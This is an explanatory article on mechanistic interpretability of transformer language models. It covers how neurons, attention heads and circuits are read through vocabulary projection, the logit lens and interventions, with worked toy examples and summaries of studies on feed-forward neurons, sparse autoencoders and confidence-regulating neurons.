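# Reading neurons, attention heads and circuits to explain language model behaviour and in-context learning

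## How can a neuron or an attention head be read in words?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Language models need this work because nobody writes their mechanisms by hand. Developers design the training process, which produces large arrays of unlabelled numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) begins its review of the field with this point.

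One group of methods labels parts of a model with words from the model's own vocabulary. A language model ends its computation by converting an internal vector into a score for every word it knows. Researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier vectors, including the output of a single part of the model, to list the words that part makes more or less likely. If a part raises the scores of "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", researchers can provisionally describe it as promoting days of the week.

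### From text to a next-token prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then predicts the next token at every position.

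Each position has one vector that is updated as the computation moves through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The stream itself does no processing. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

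Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in a layer, move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that position and all earlier ones. It transforms the vectors at those positions, sums them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The parameters in a head's QK circuit determine where it attends, and those in its OV circuit determine what it writes. In standard descriptions, the model joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the outputs, so it makes sense to speak of what a particular head wrote.

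A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. Each neuron multiplies the stream by a fixed set of input weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then scales its value vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. The value vector doesn't change after training, so the text affects only the number that scales it. Researchers often describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories because each neuron pairs an input pattern with a stored output.

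After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the rescaled final vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

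### The prediction as a sum

The final stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each part and adding up afterwards. So the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out in full. In words, for any token *t*:

logit of *t* = (embedding · *u*) + sum over all heads (head output · *u*) + sum over all feed-forward layers (layer output · *u*)

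Here *u* is the unembedding vector of *t*, and the dot is the dot product. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons, so the last term splits into one number per neuron. Each number is a component's direct effect, meaning the amount it adds to the token's score directly, not through later components.

Layer normalisation complicates this a little, because it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream. The usual remedy is to run the model, record the standard deviation, and treat it as a constant. With the scale fixed, the contributions add up to approximately the correct token's logit, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains for its own analysis.

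### Three vectors to project

Vocabulary projection means multiplying an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens score highest. What the result means depends on the vector.

Without running a prompt, a researcher can project a fixed weight vector, such as a neuron's value vector, onto the vocabulary. The result shows which tokens the neuron would favour whenever it was active, whatever the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that individual neurons often favour clusters of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". Such a list doesn't show when the neuron is active or how strongly. An attention head has no single value vector, because what it writes depends on the tokens it attends to. For a head, a researcher can instead read the weights as a table with a row for each token the head might attend to and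 a column for each token it might then promote.

Direct logit attribution projects a component's actual output on one input to measure how much the component added to a token's score in that prompt. For a neuron, this is the projection of its value vector multiplied by its activation, so a neuron whose value vector strongly promotes "news" contributes nothing if its activation is zero. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a version for heads that splits the contribution by source position. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", the split shows whether that came from the position where "Mary" appeared earlier in the sentence or from somewhere else.

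The third candidate is the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, which can be read with the logit lens. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and tested it on GPT-2. The researcher takes the stream after, say, layer 10, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to it, and looks at the resulting predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the output as what the model would predict if later layers added nothing to the stream. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how the prediction changes from one layer to the next.

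*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why instructions that forbid a word sometimes backfire. It used the lens to trace the forbidden word's probability through all 28 layers of a model. In every condition, the probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 and then rose steeply. In the runs where the instruction succeeded, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell, while in the failures it kept climbing. The lens reproduces the model's real output exactly at the last layer, which the study checked for every prompt, but it gives only an estimate at earlier layers. A reading at layer 25 alone would have overstated the forbidden word's chances in the successful runs.

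The logit lens and direct logit attribution are easy to confuse because both produce ranked lists of words for a particular prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), attribution identifies which components write the answer into the residual stream, whereas the lens identifies where the answer becomes visible. An answer can become visible at layer 20 because one head there wrote it, or because twenty earlier components each contributed a little and their total only then raised the answer above other words.

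### A worked example

For example, a model with a two-dimensional stream and three words might have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (−1, −1) for "store". If the stream at the last position is (0.5, 1.0) and we ignore normalisation for now, the dot products give logits of 0.5 for "Mary", 1.0 for "John" and −1.5 for "store", so "John" has the highest logit.

Now an attention head writes the vector (2, −0.5). Projecting that vector alone gives +2 for Mary, −0.5 for John and −1.5 for store, which are exactly the changes in the three logits. The table also shows the cases where a different component writes (1, 3) instead and where both components write.

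| What gets added | Stream | Logits: Mary, John, store | Mary minus John | Probabilities: Mary, John, store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.5, 1.0, −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| Head: (2, −0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.5, 0.5, −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 |
| Other component: (1, 3) | (1.5, 4.0) | 1.5, 4.0, −5.5 | −2.5 | 0.08, 0.92, 0.00 |
| Both | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5, 3.5, −7.0 | 0.0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |

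As its projection suggests, the head favours Mary. It moves Mary's logit minus John's from −0.5 to 2.0, which raises Mary's probability from 0.36 to 0.88. The other component raises Mary's logit by 1 but John's by 3, so Mary's probability falls to about 0.08. A researcher who looked only at Mary's logit would wrongly count this component as supporting Mary.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every term in the softmax by the same factor, which would cancel. Ferrando and colleagues note in a footnote that logits have no absolute scale. Raising e to the difference between two logits gives the ratio of the two probabilities. With the head in place, the difference is 2.0, so Mary is about 7.4 times as probable as John.

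For this reason, researchers who study a choice between two answers usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, recommend it because it ignores components that promote both answers equally. Where no obvious rival exists, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) subtracts the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary, which removes any constant that a component adds to every logit. In the toy vocabulary, however, the three unembedding vectors already average to zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. The vector (1, 3) still scores +1 for Mary while making her less likely, because the score compares Mary with the average word instead of with John, her actual rival.

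The bottom row of the table shows another reason to count in logits. When both components write, their effects on the logit difference add up exactly (−0.5 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 0), but their effects on the probability do not. Alone, the head raises Mary's probability by 0.52 and the other component lowers it by 0.28. Adding both changes to the starting probability would give 0.59 (allowing for rounding), but the actual probability is 0.50. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this mismatch to the softmax and proposes a way to divide the probability itself among layers. The division is exact, but it omits each layer's indirect effects through later layers.

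Freezing the scale introduces an error because removing the head's output also changes the normalisation divisor. One common variant of normalisation divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. With the head's output included, the divisor is 1.80, so the frozen-scale method attributes 2.5 / 1.80 = 1.39 points of logit difference to the head. Without that output, the stream would have been shorter and the divisor only 0.79. When each case uses its own divisor, the head moves the difference from −0.63 to 1.11, a change of 1.74, so the frozen-scale estimate is about a fifth too low.

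In a real model the gap can be larger. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the frozen-scale estimate with the exact effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated the exact effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The frozen-scale estimates for the correct token were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They then retrained the model briefly while replacing each normalisation step, one after another, with a fixed linear one. In the resulting model the error was zero, but prediction was slightly worse (a loss of 2.88 on one test set, against 2.79 for the original). The exact attributions apply only to the retrained model's own components.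 In the ordinary GPT-2 small, a single head's score is a rough guide to the size of its effect, and small gaps between two heads' scores mean little.

### From a reading to a test

All these projections follow only the direct path from a component to the output. Later heads and neurons also take their input from the residual stream, so a component can change the answer indirectly by changing what they write. Projecting the component's own output does not show this indirect effect.

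Adding a third coordinate to the toy model's stream shows the problem. All three unembedding vectors are zero in that coordinate, so it doesn't directly affect any logit. An early neuron writes (0, 0, 1), and the head from the example now writes its (2, −0.5, 0) only when the third coordinate is 1. Without the neuron, the head writes nothing, and Mary's probability drops from 0.88 back to 0.36. Yet projecting the neuron's output gives zero for every word in the vocabulary, which would wrongly suggest that the neuron has no bearing on the choice between Mary and John.

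A component's direct effect is the change its own output makes to the logits, such as the head's 2.5 points of logit difference. Its indirect effect is the change it makes through later components. The same 2.5 points are an indirect effect of the neuron that switched the head on. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the logit lens is limited because unembedding a vector measures only its direct effect.

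This also helps resolve an apparent disagreement between surveys about vocabulary projection. Zhang and colleagues rate its evidence as merely correlational, and Rai and colleagues advise the same caution, while Sharkey and colleagues treat projection as measuring a causal quantity. The causal description is fair for a component's actual output in the final sum, apart from the error introduced by normalisation, because the projected number is part of the logit. The correlational description fits the further inference from "this head raises the logits of names here" to "this head's job is to supply names", which the arithmetic does not support.

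Reading the stream at an intermediate layer requires even more caution. The lens assumes that middle layers use the same directions for words as the last layer does. This assumption fails so badly in some models that researchers have trained corrected versions of the lens, such as the tuned lens. Even where the assumption holds, *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and that the information the model goes on to use may never appear as a top token. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such overwriting in neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, which suggests that these neurons delete the information they detect. A word list for such a neuron would show which words it makes less likely, but a reader could easily miss that the neuron is clearing space in the stream.

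A description in words of a neuron or attention head is a hypothesis about what it does. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often presented such hypotheses as conclusions. Testing one requires changing something inside the model while it runs (an intervention) and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's information by setting its output to zero or to an average over many inputs. In the toy model, setting the head's output to zero cuts the probability of "Mary" from 0.88 to 0.36. Ablation is a broader test than projection because every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream, so the result combines direct and indirect effects. However, the component may never produce an output of zero, and the model may perform badly only because later components receive unusual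 input. Averages can cause the same problem. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie along a circle, whose average is the centre, where no real output falls. Later components may also compensate for the loss, as Ferrando and colleagues note, which makes an important component look dispensable.

Activation patching avoids artificial values by replacing a component's output with its output on another input. For example, one can run a model on "The capital of Italy is", save the output of one head, insert it into a run on "The capital of France is", and measure how far the prediction moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". This tests whether the head's usual output is necessary for "Paris", while inserting the French output into the Italian run tests whether that output is sufficient to bring "Paris" back, at least in part.

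Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for the name of a city, so patching would miss a component that only makes the answer a city, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. Patching every component also takes a lot of compute, because each intervention normally requires another run of the model and a large model has many components. Researchers therefore tend to use projections to pick candidate components, and then intervene only on those.

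Components rarely produce a behaviour alone. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe a small circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model, in which two attention heads continue repeated text. Suppose the input contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. One head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". At the new "D", a second head finds that record and promotes "urs" as the next token. Because the first head writes at an earlier position, it has no direct effect on this prediction and contributes only through the second head.

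This circuit also performs a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict better without any change to its weights. In a harder case, a model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" can answer "slow" without being told that the task is to give opposites. Elhage and colleagues argued that copying heads can explain in-context learning in the small models they studied, which had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They did not claim this for models of ordinary size.

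## What do single neurons add to a prediction?

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer's layers. Suppose the vector *x* enters such a layer. Neuron *i* has input weights *kᵢ* and a value vector *vᵢ*, and *f* is the nonlinear function that turns a dot product into an activation. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer's output is

output = *f*(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + … = sum over all neurons of *mᵢ* *vᵢ*

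where *mᵢ* = *f*(*x* · *kᵢ*) is the neuron's activation. Before the final normalisation, each neuron's direct effect on a token with unembedding vector *u* is therefore *mᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *u*). The activation is the same for every token, so it stretches or shrinks the neuron's scores without changing their order.

A negative activation reverses a value vector's ranking of words. ReLU, the simplest nonlinear function, prevents this by turning negative inputs into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that can go slightly below zero. Many newer models multiply two projections of the residual stream together, so their activations can be strongly negative. In these models, a value vector has two word lists, one at each end of its ranking, and the text determines which list the neuron promotes.

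Researchers who call such a layer a key-value memory treat the input weights as keys and the value vectors as values. Standard neural memories pass the matches between input and keys through a softmax, which makes the weights on the values add up to one, so a strong match reduces the weight on the others. A feed-forward layer doesn't normalize its activations in this way, and hundreds of neurons can contribute to its output at once.

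### Matching keys to text and values to next words

Any layer of this form fits the description, even if its keys respond to nothing a person would recognise. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew ten neurons at random from the 4,096 in each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 prefixes (sentences cut off at some point) in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

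The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the last word was. Wording patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of topic or meaning dominated layers 10 to 16. As a check that didn't rely on the students, the researchers took the prefixes that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons and deleted single tokens from them. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond less to exact wording.

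These results describe each neuron only when it is most active. Three matches out of 25 is a low threshold, and one person annotated each neuron. The study also had no comparison set of random prefixes to show how many patterns people find by chance.

Geva and colleagues used a sharper test for the value vectors. They projected each vector onto the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, but to at most 3.5%. A uniformly random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000 words would be right 0.0004% of the time, but that is an easy standard to beat because words such as "the" follow many prefixes.

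The clearest cases matched the actual next word much more often. The researchers selected the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word matched the continuation of at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. One neuron in layer 16 promotes "line" and responds to text such as "one ship of the". The word "line" followed 84% of its top 50 prefixes. For a neuron that promotes "jail", the figure was 4%.

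The researchers suggest that the failure in lower layers may occur because those layers don't use the same directions for words as the last layer does. The logit lens also depends on layers sharing these directions, so a poor word list for an early neuron may be the result of a bad translation rather than a sign that the neuron has no clear role.

Even a neuron that clearly promotes one word rarely determines its layer's top word. On 4,000 prefixes from outside the training data, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. This can easily happen because a layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. If one neuron adds 3 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", and another adds 3 to "car" and 2 to "dog", then "dog" has the highest total, 4, although it is neither neuron's top word. In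 60% of the cases where a neuron's top word did match its layer's, the word was a very common and easily predicted one, such as "the" or "of".

Similarly, adding the layer's output to the residual stream usually left the stream's top word unchanged. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top word. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a feed-forward layer might work by lowering the probability of the top word, so that another word replaces it.

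### Do the word lists mean anything?

In a follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a value vector's top words had something in common, rather than whether its top word was the next word. They used the same Wikipedia model, which they called WikiLM, and the 12-layer GPT-2. They took ten value vectors from each layer, giving 160 for WikiLM and 120 for GPT-2. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

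The students did the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and for the complete outputs of feed-forward layers on real text. The table shows the share of top tokens the students could assign to a concept.

| What the researchers projected | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
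| Whole-layer outputs, not counting stopwords and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Value vectors scored more than twice as high as random vectors in both models. The random score also measures how readily people find patterns in arbitrary lists. For WikiLM, that score came entirely from names, which make up much of the model's vocabulary, and the students found no pattern of meaning or grammar in its random vectors. In GPT-2, they assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens to a concept based on meaning, compared with 4% for the random vectors.

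However, nearly half of the tokens in WikiLM and almost two-thirds in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think these figures understate how much the vectors encode, because the lists contain rare words, word fragments and words with several meanings, and annotators saw them without context. That is plausible, but it can't be checked from the lists alone. The share of tokens that did fit a concept also varied by layer, from about 20% to 65% in GPT-2, so the average is a poor guide to any particular neuron.

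Whole-layer outputs look readable only when patterns such as "common function words" are counted. Without those patterns, they score slightly below random vectors. The earlier finding about sums helps to explain this. A layer's output mixes hundreds of value vectors, so its top words may be ones that many neurons favour a little. In the last two layers of WikiLM, the researchers attributed the result to a few extreme neurons that swamped the rest. Finding readable words therefore requires looking at neurons one at a time, even though the model uses only their sum.

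Normalisation had a smaller effect on the lists. When the researchers projected GPT-2's value vectors with and without it, the two top-30 lists overlapped by 64.5% on average. They had almost no overlap with the lists of random vectors.

### Promoting words or eliminating them

In the title of their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues claim more than that the lists are readable. Their account, which replaced the veto conjecture, is that feed-forward layers bring a word to the top mainly by raising its score, not by lowering its rivals' scores.

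To test it, they ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences and looked for two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's final prediction into first place, where it stays through the last layer. In an elimination event, a layer moves the top-ranked word out of first place. For each sentence, they used the elimination event in which the top word fell furthest. They then measured how much the ten strongest neurons in the layer where each event occurred added to the logit of the rising or falling word. They ranked neurons by the size of the activation times the length of the value vector.

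| Event | Highest of the ten | Mean | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

In GPT-2, a few neurons clearly promoted rising words, while the positive and negative scores for falling words nearly cancelled out. Geva and colleagues concluded that words fall mostly because other words overtake them. The evidence from WikiLM is weaker, because the mean score for rising words was almost zero and only the highest score stood out.

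The test also covers only ten neurons in a layer, or 0.24% of them. These typically account for about 5% of the total size of all the layer's neuron outputs, so thousands of small negative scores among the rest could add up to an effect the table misses. It leaves out the scores of rival words too, and whether a word is overtaken depends on its score relative to theirs.

A further problem concerns the step from logits to probabilities. Geva and colleagues write that a neuron with a positive score for a word increases that word's probability. Their derivation treats the softmax's normalising term as a constant, but the neuron changes that term too. If *s* is the amount that the neuron adds to a word's logit, then

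new probability = old probability × e^*s* ÷ *A*

where *A* is the average of e^*s* over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each word's old probability. The word becomes more likely only if its own e^*s* is larger than *A*. In the toy model, the component that helped John more than Mary made *A* about 12.9, far above Mary's own factor of 2.72, so Mary became less likely despite her positive score.

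The normalising term is the same for every word, so it can't affect their order. The claim about promotion is about order, and it would be better supported if the scores were logit differences, because a neuron that added the same amount to every word would look like a strong promoter in the table.

The researchers also found that their account doesn't hold in the last few layers of both models, where some strong neurons gave the leading word large negative scores. They traced the most extreme scores to small groups of neurons, under 2% of the total, that promote either very common tokens or very unlikely ones. These neurons were mostly active when the input was very short or the next word was obvious. A group in the last layers promotes unlikely tokens. The researchers suggest that such neurons leave a finished prediction unchanged, because boosting words with almost no chance doesn't change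 which word leads.

As a practical check, they used the ten strongest neurons in each layer of WikiLM to guess when the answer had settled, so that the model could stop early. The rule gave the model's final answer 94.1% of the time and saved 20% of the computation, performing about as well as classifiers trained on the full residual stream. Strong neurons therefore provide useful information about the state of the prediction, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

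Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that much of the suppression happens at the very end of the network. They projected the value vectors of every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points, and examined how each neuron's scores were distributed across the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others almost unchanged, while suppression neurons strongly lower a small related set, such as tokens containing an opening bracket. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. All five copies had this pattern, and so, largely, did five models from another family, Pythia, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

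Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the 2022 claim to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts. The two claims differ partly because the words related to a suppression neuron's subject are at the bottom of its ranking, so annotators who read only a vector's top 30 tokens would miss them.

Even an accurate list of the words a neuron suppresses can mislead readers about when the neuron is active. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. They guess that a neuron that suppresses years, for example, responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

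Most neurons don't have such clear roles. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if, over 100 million tokens, neurons in other copies of the model were active on much the same inputs. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium qualified. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers were recognisable as predictors, suppressors or neurons that split the vocabulary into two groups. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages, and that ablating them significantly raised the models' prediction error.

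### Switching neurons on

The readings so far come from multiplying weights and watching activations, but Geva and colleagues also tested some by intervention. They searched the word lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for ten value vectors that promote harmless, positive words, such as "thanks" and "congratulations" for one vector and "peaceful", "stable" and "calm" for another. The search took less than five minutes. They then held all ten activations at 3, a fairly high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. They measured the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic classifier, the Perspective API. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text.

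| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors graded harmless by the classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an existing method | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors nearly halved the share of toxic continuations but did the most damage to prediction. The third row is the experiment's closest thing to a control. It uses ten vectors sampled at random from those whose top 30 tokens the classifier considered non-toxic. The researchers held these activations at 3 as well, but toxicity fell by only about 6 percentage points. This suggests that the content of the word lists mattered and that the hand-picked vectors didn't reduce toxicity merely by disturbing the network.

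The experiment supports the interpretation of what these vectors write, because someone predicted from a list of words that adding more of a vector would make the text more polite, and it did. It doesn't show that GPT-2 ordinarily uses these neurons to avoid toxic language. The researchers forced them on at every step, whatever the text was about, and didn't test whether switching them off increased toxicity. The comparison is also imperfect because the two sets of vectors worsened perplexity by different amounts, and some of the improvement may come from the model producing more stock phrases of thanks. The experiment tested only one hand-picked set, so it doesn't show how often choosing vectors this way would work as well.

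Disabling neurons tests whether a model depends on them. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave multilingual models such as BLOOMZ-7B the same inputs in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token. When they disabled the neurons that were active in every language, performance fell by up to 91.6%. This shows that a large group of neurons matters, but it doesn't test any one neuron's word list. They also found that almost no neuron stayed in the same category, such as "active in all languages" or "active in one", across all the examples of a task, which makes fixed labels hard to justify.

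### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers adopted these networks because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they hoped each feature would correspond to only one.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked how much this extra network improves on the original neurons. They tested both with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active neurons for each token, and used models with random weights as a baseline. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about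 2 billion parameters.

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can another model predict activity from a description? (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Can a few features identify a property of the text? (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Is a simple concept split over many features? (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
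| How much of the layer's output do the features reproduce? (1 is all) | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

For the first measure, GPT-4o described each feature from texts that activated it, then had to identify which of 14 new texts would also activate it. Sparse autoencoders scored slightly higher, and the gap almost closed when the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons. But those ten neurons reproduce just 16% of the variation in the layer's output, so they cover much less of what the layer does. The scores also mean little on their own, because the test as the paper describes it has two active texts among the 14. Marking every text inactive would be right 86% of the time, which is better than any score in the row.

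The untrained model also scores nearly as well as the trained neurons at identifying properties of the text, and it hardly ever splits concepts, so a low splitting score isn't evidence that neurons represent anything. Sparse autoencoders did better than neurons at separating properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041), but Ye and colleagues found this measure unstable and gave it little weight. Both methods scored close to zero on a test of whether an edit could change one fact about an entity, such as a country's continent.

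One of the researchers then judged 50 features from each source without knowing where they came from. The judge found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features. In the 2020 study, by contrast, annotators found a pattern for every neuron. The two studies used different models and different standards. The 2020 study counted three similar prefixes out of 25 as a pattern, whereas this judge required a clear pattern across ten texts.

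The comparison also covered transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. If a transcoder only made a layer's existing contents easier to see, its features should often resemble the original value vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, only 3.2% of the features closely matched a value vector, and 66% didn't match one even loosely. Transcoder features could be finer pieces of what the neurons do or artifacts of training, and Ye and colleagues can't tell which from their data.

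Their study used ready-made autoencoders of fixed sizes, and transcoders were available for only some of the models. They also judged neurons mostly by what activates them, so the study gives little evidence on whether the words in a value vector's list describe the neuron's effect. The title's phrase "nearly as interpretable" is fair as a comparison, but about 70% of the sampled features on both sides were unreadable.

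### Neurons that change confidence instead of words

Some neurons have a large effect on the output even though projecting them onto the vocabulary reveals almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, where a neuron can affect only the final prediction. It had the 15th-largest weights in the model, and because training penalises large weights, a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Yet its scores varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron, so it seemed to favour no word over any other.

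Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They split the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly it responds to each. The response is close to zero for about a dozen of them, so writing in those directions barely changes the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

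That output still affects the final normalisation, because a large vector in the unread directions increases the divisor. This shrinks the rest of the stream, including the parts that determine the logits. Suppose two words have logits of 6 and 3, which gives the first a probability of 0.95 if they are the only candidates. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 3 and 1.5, and the first word's probability falls to 0.82. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

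To check this, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in prediction error twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution usually freezes the divisor too, so it misses the effect that entropy neurons have through it.

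The strongest of the six neurons acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the error when the model is right and preventing large errors when it is confidently wrong. Its effect was especially clear on repeated text, where a model can become very sure of the next word. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once, and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%.

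Entropy neurons also appear in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that raising such a neuron's activation sometimes made the prediction more confident, so the divisor doesn't fully explain how these neurons work.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second way of regulating confidence, which is visible in the logits, though the affected tokens don't share a topic. Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves predictions closer to ordinary word frequencies, because on average the model gives common words more probability than their real frequency warrants. The neuron's word list alone would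 suggest the opposite. The list correctly describes what the neuron adds, but the neuron's effect depends on what the rest of the model has already predicted.

Other neurons act mainly on attention heads. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in the next layer attend more to the first token of the text. The head copies very little from that token, so its output is smaller. When they removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

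## What do an attention head's weights show about its job?

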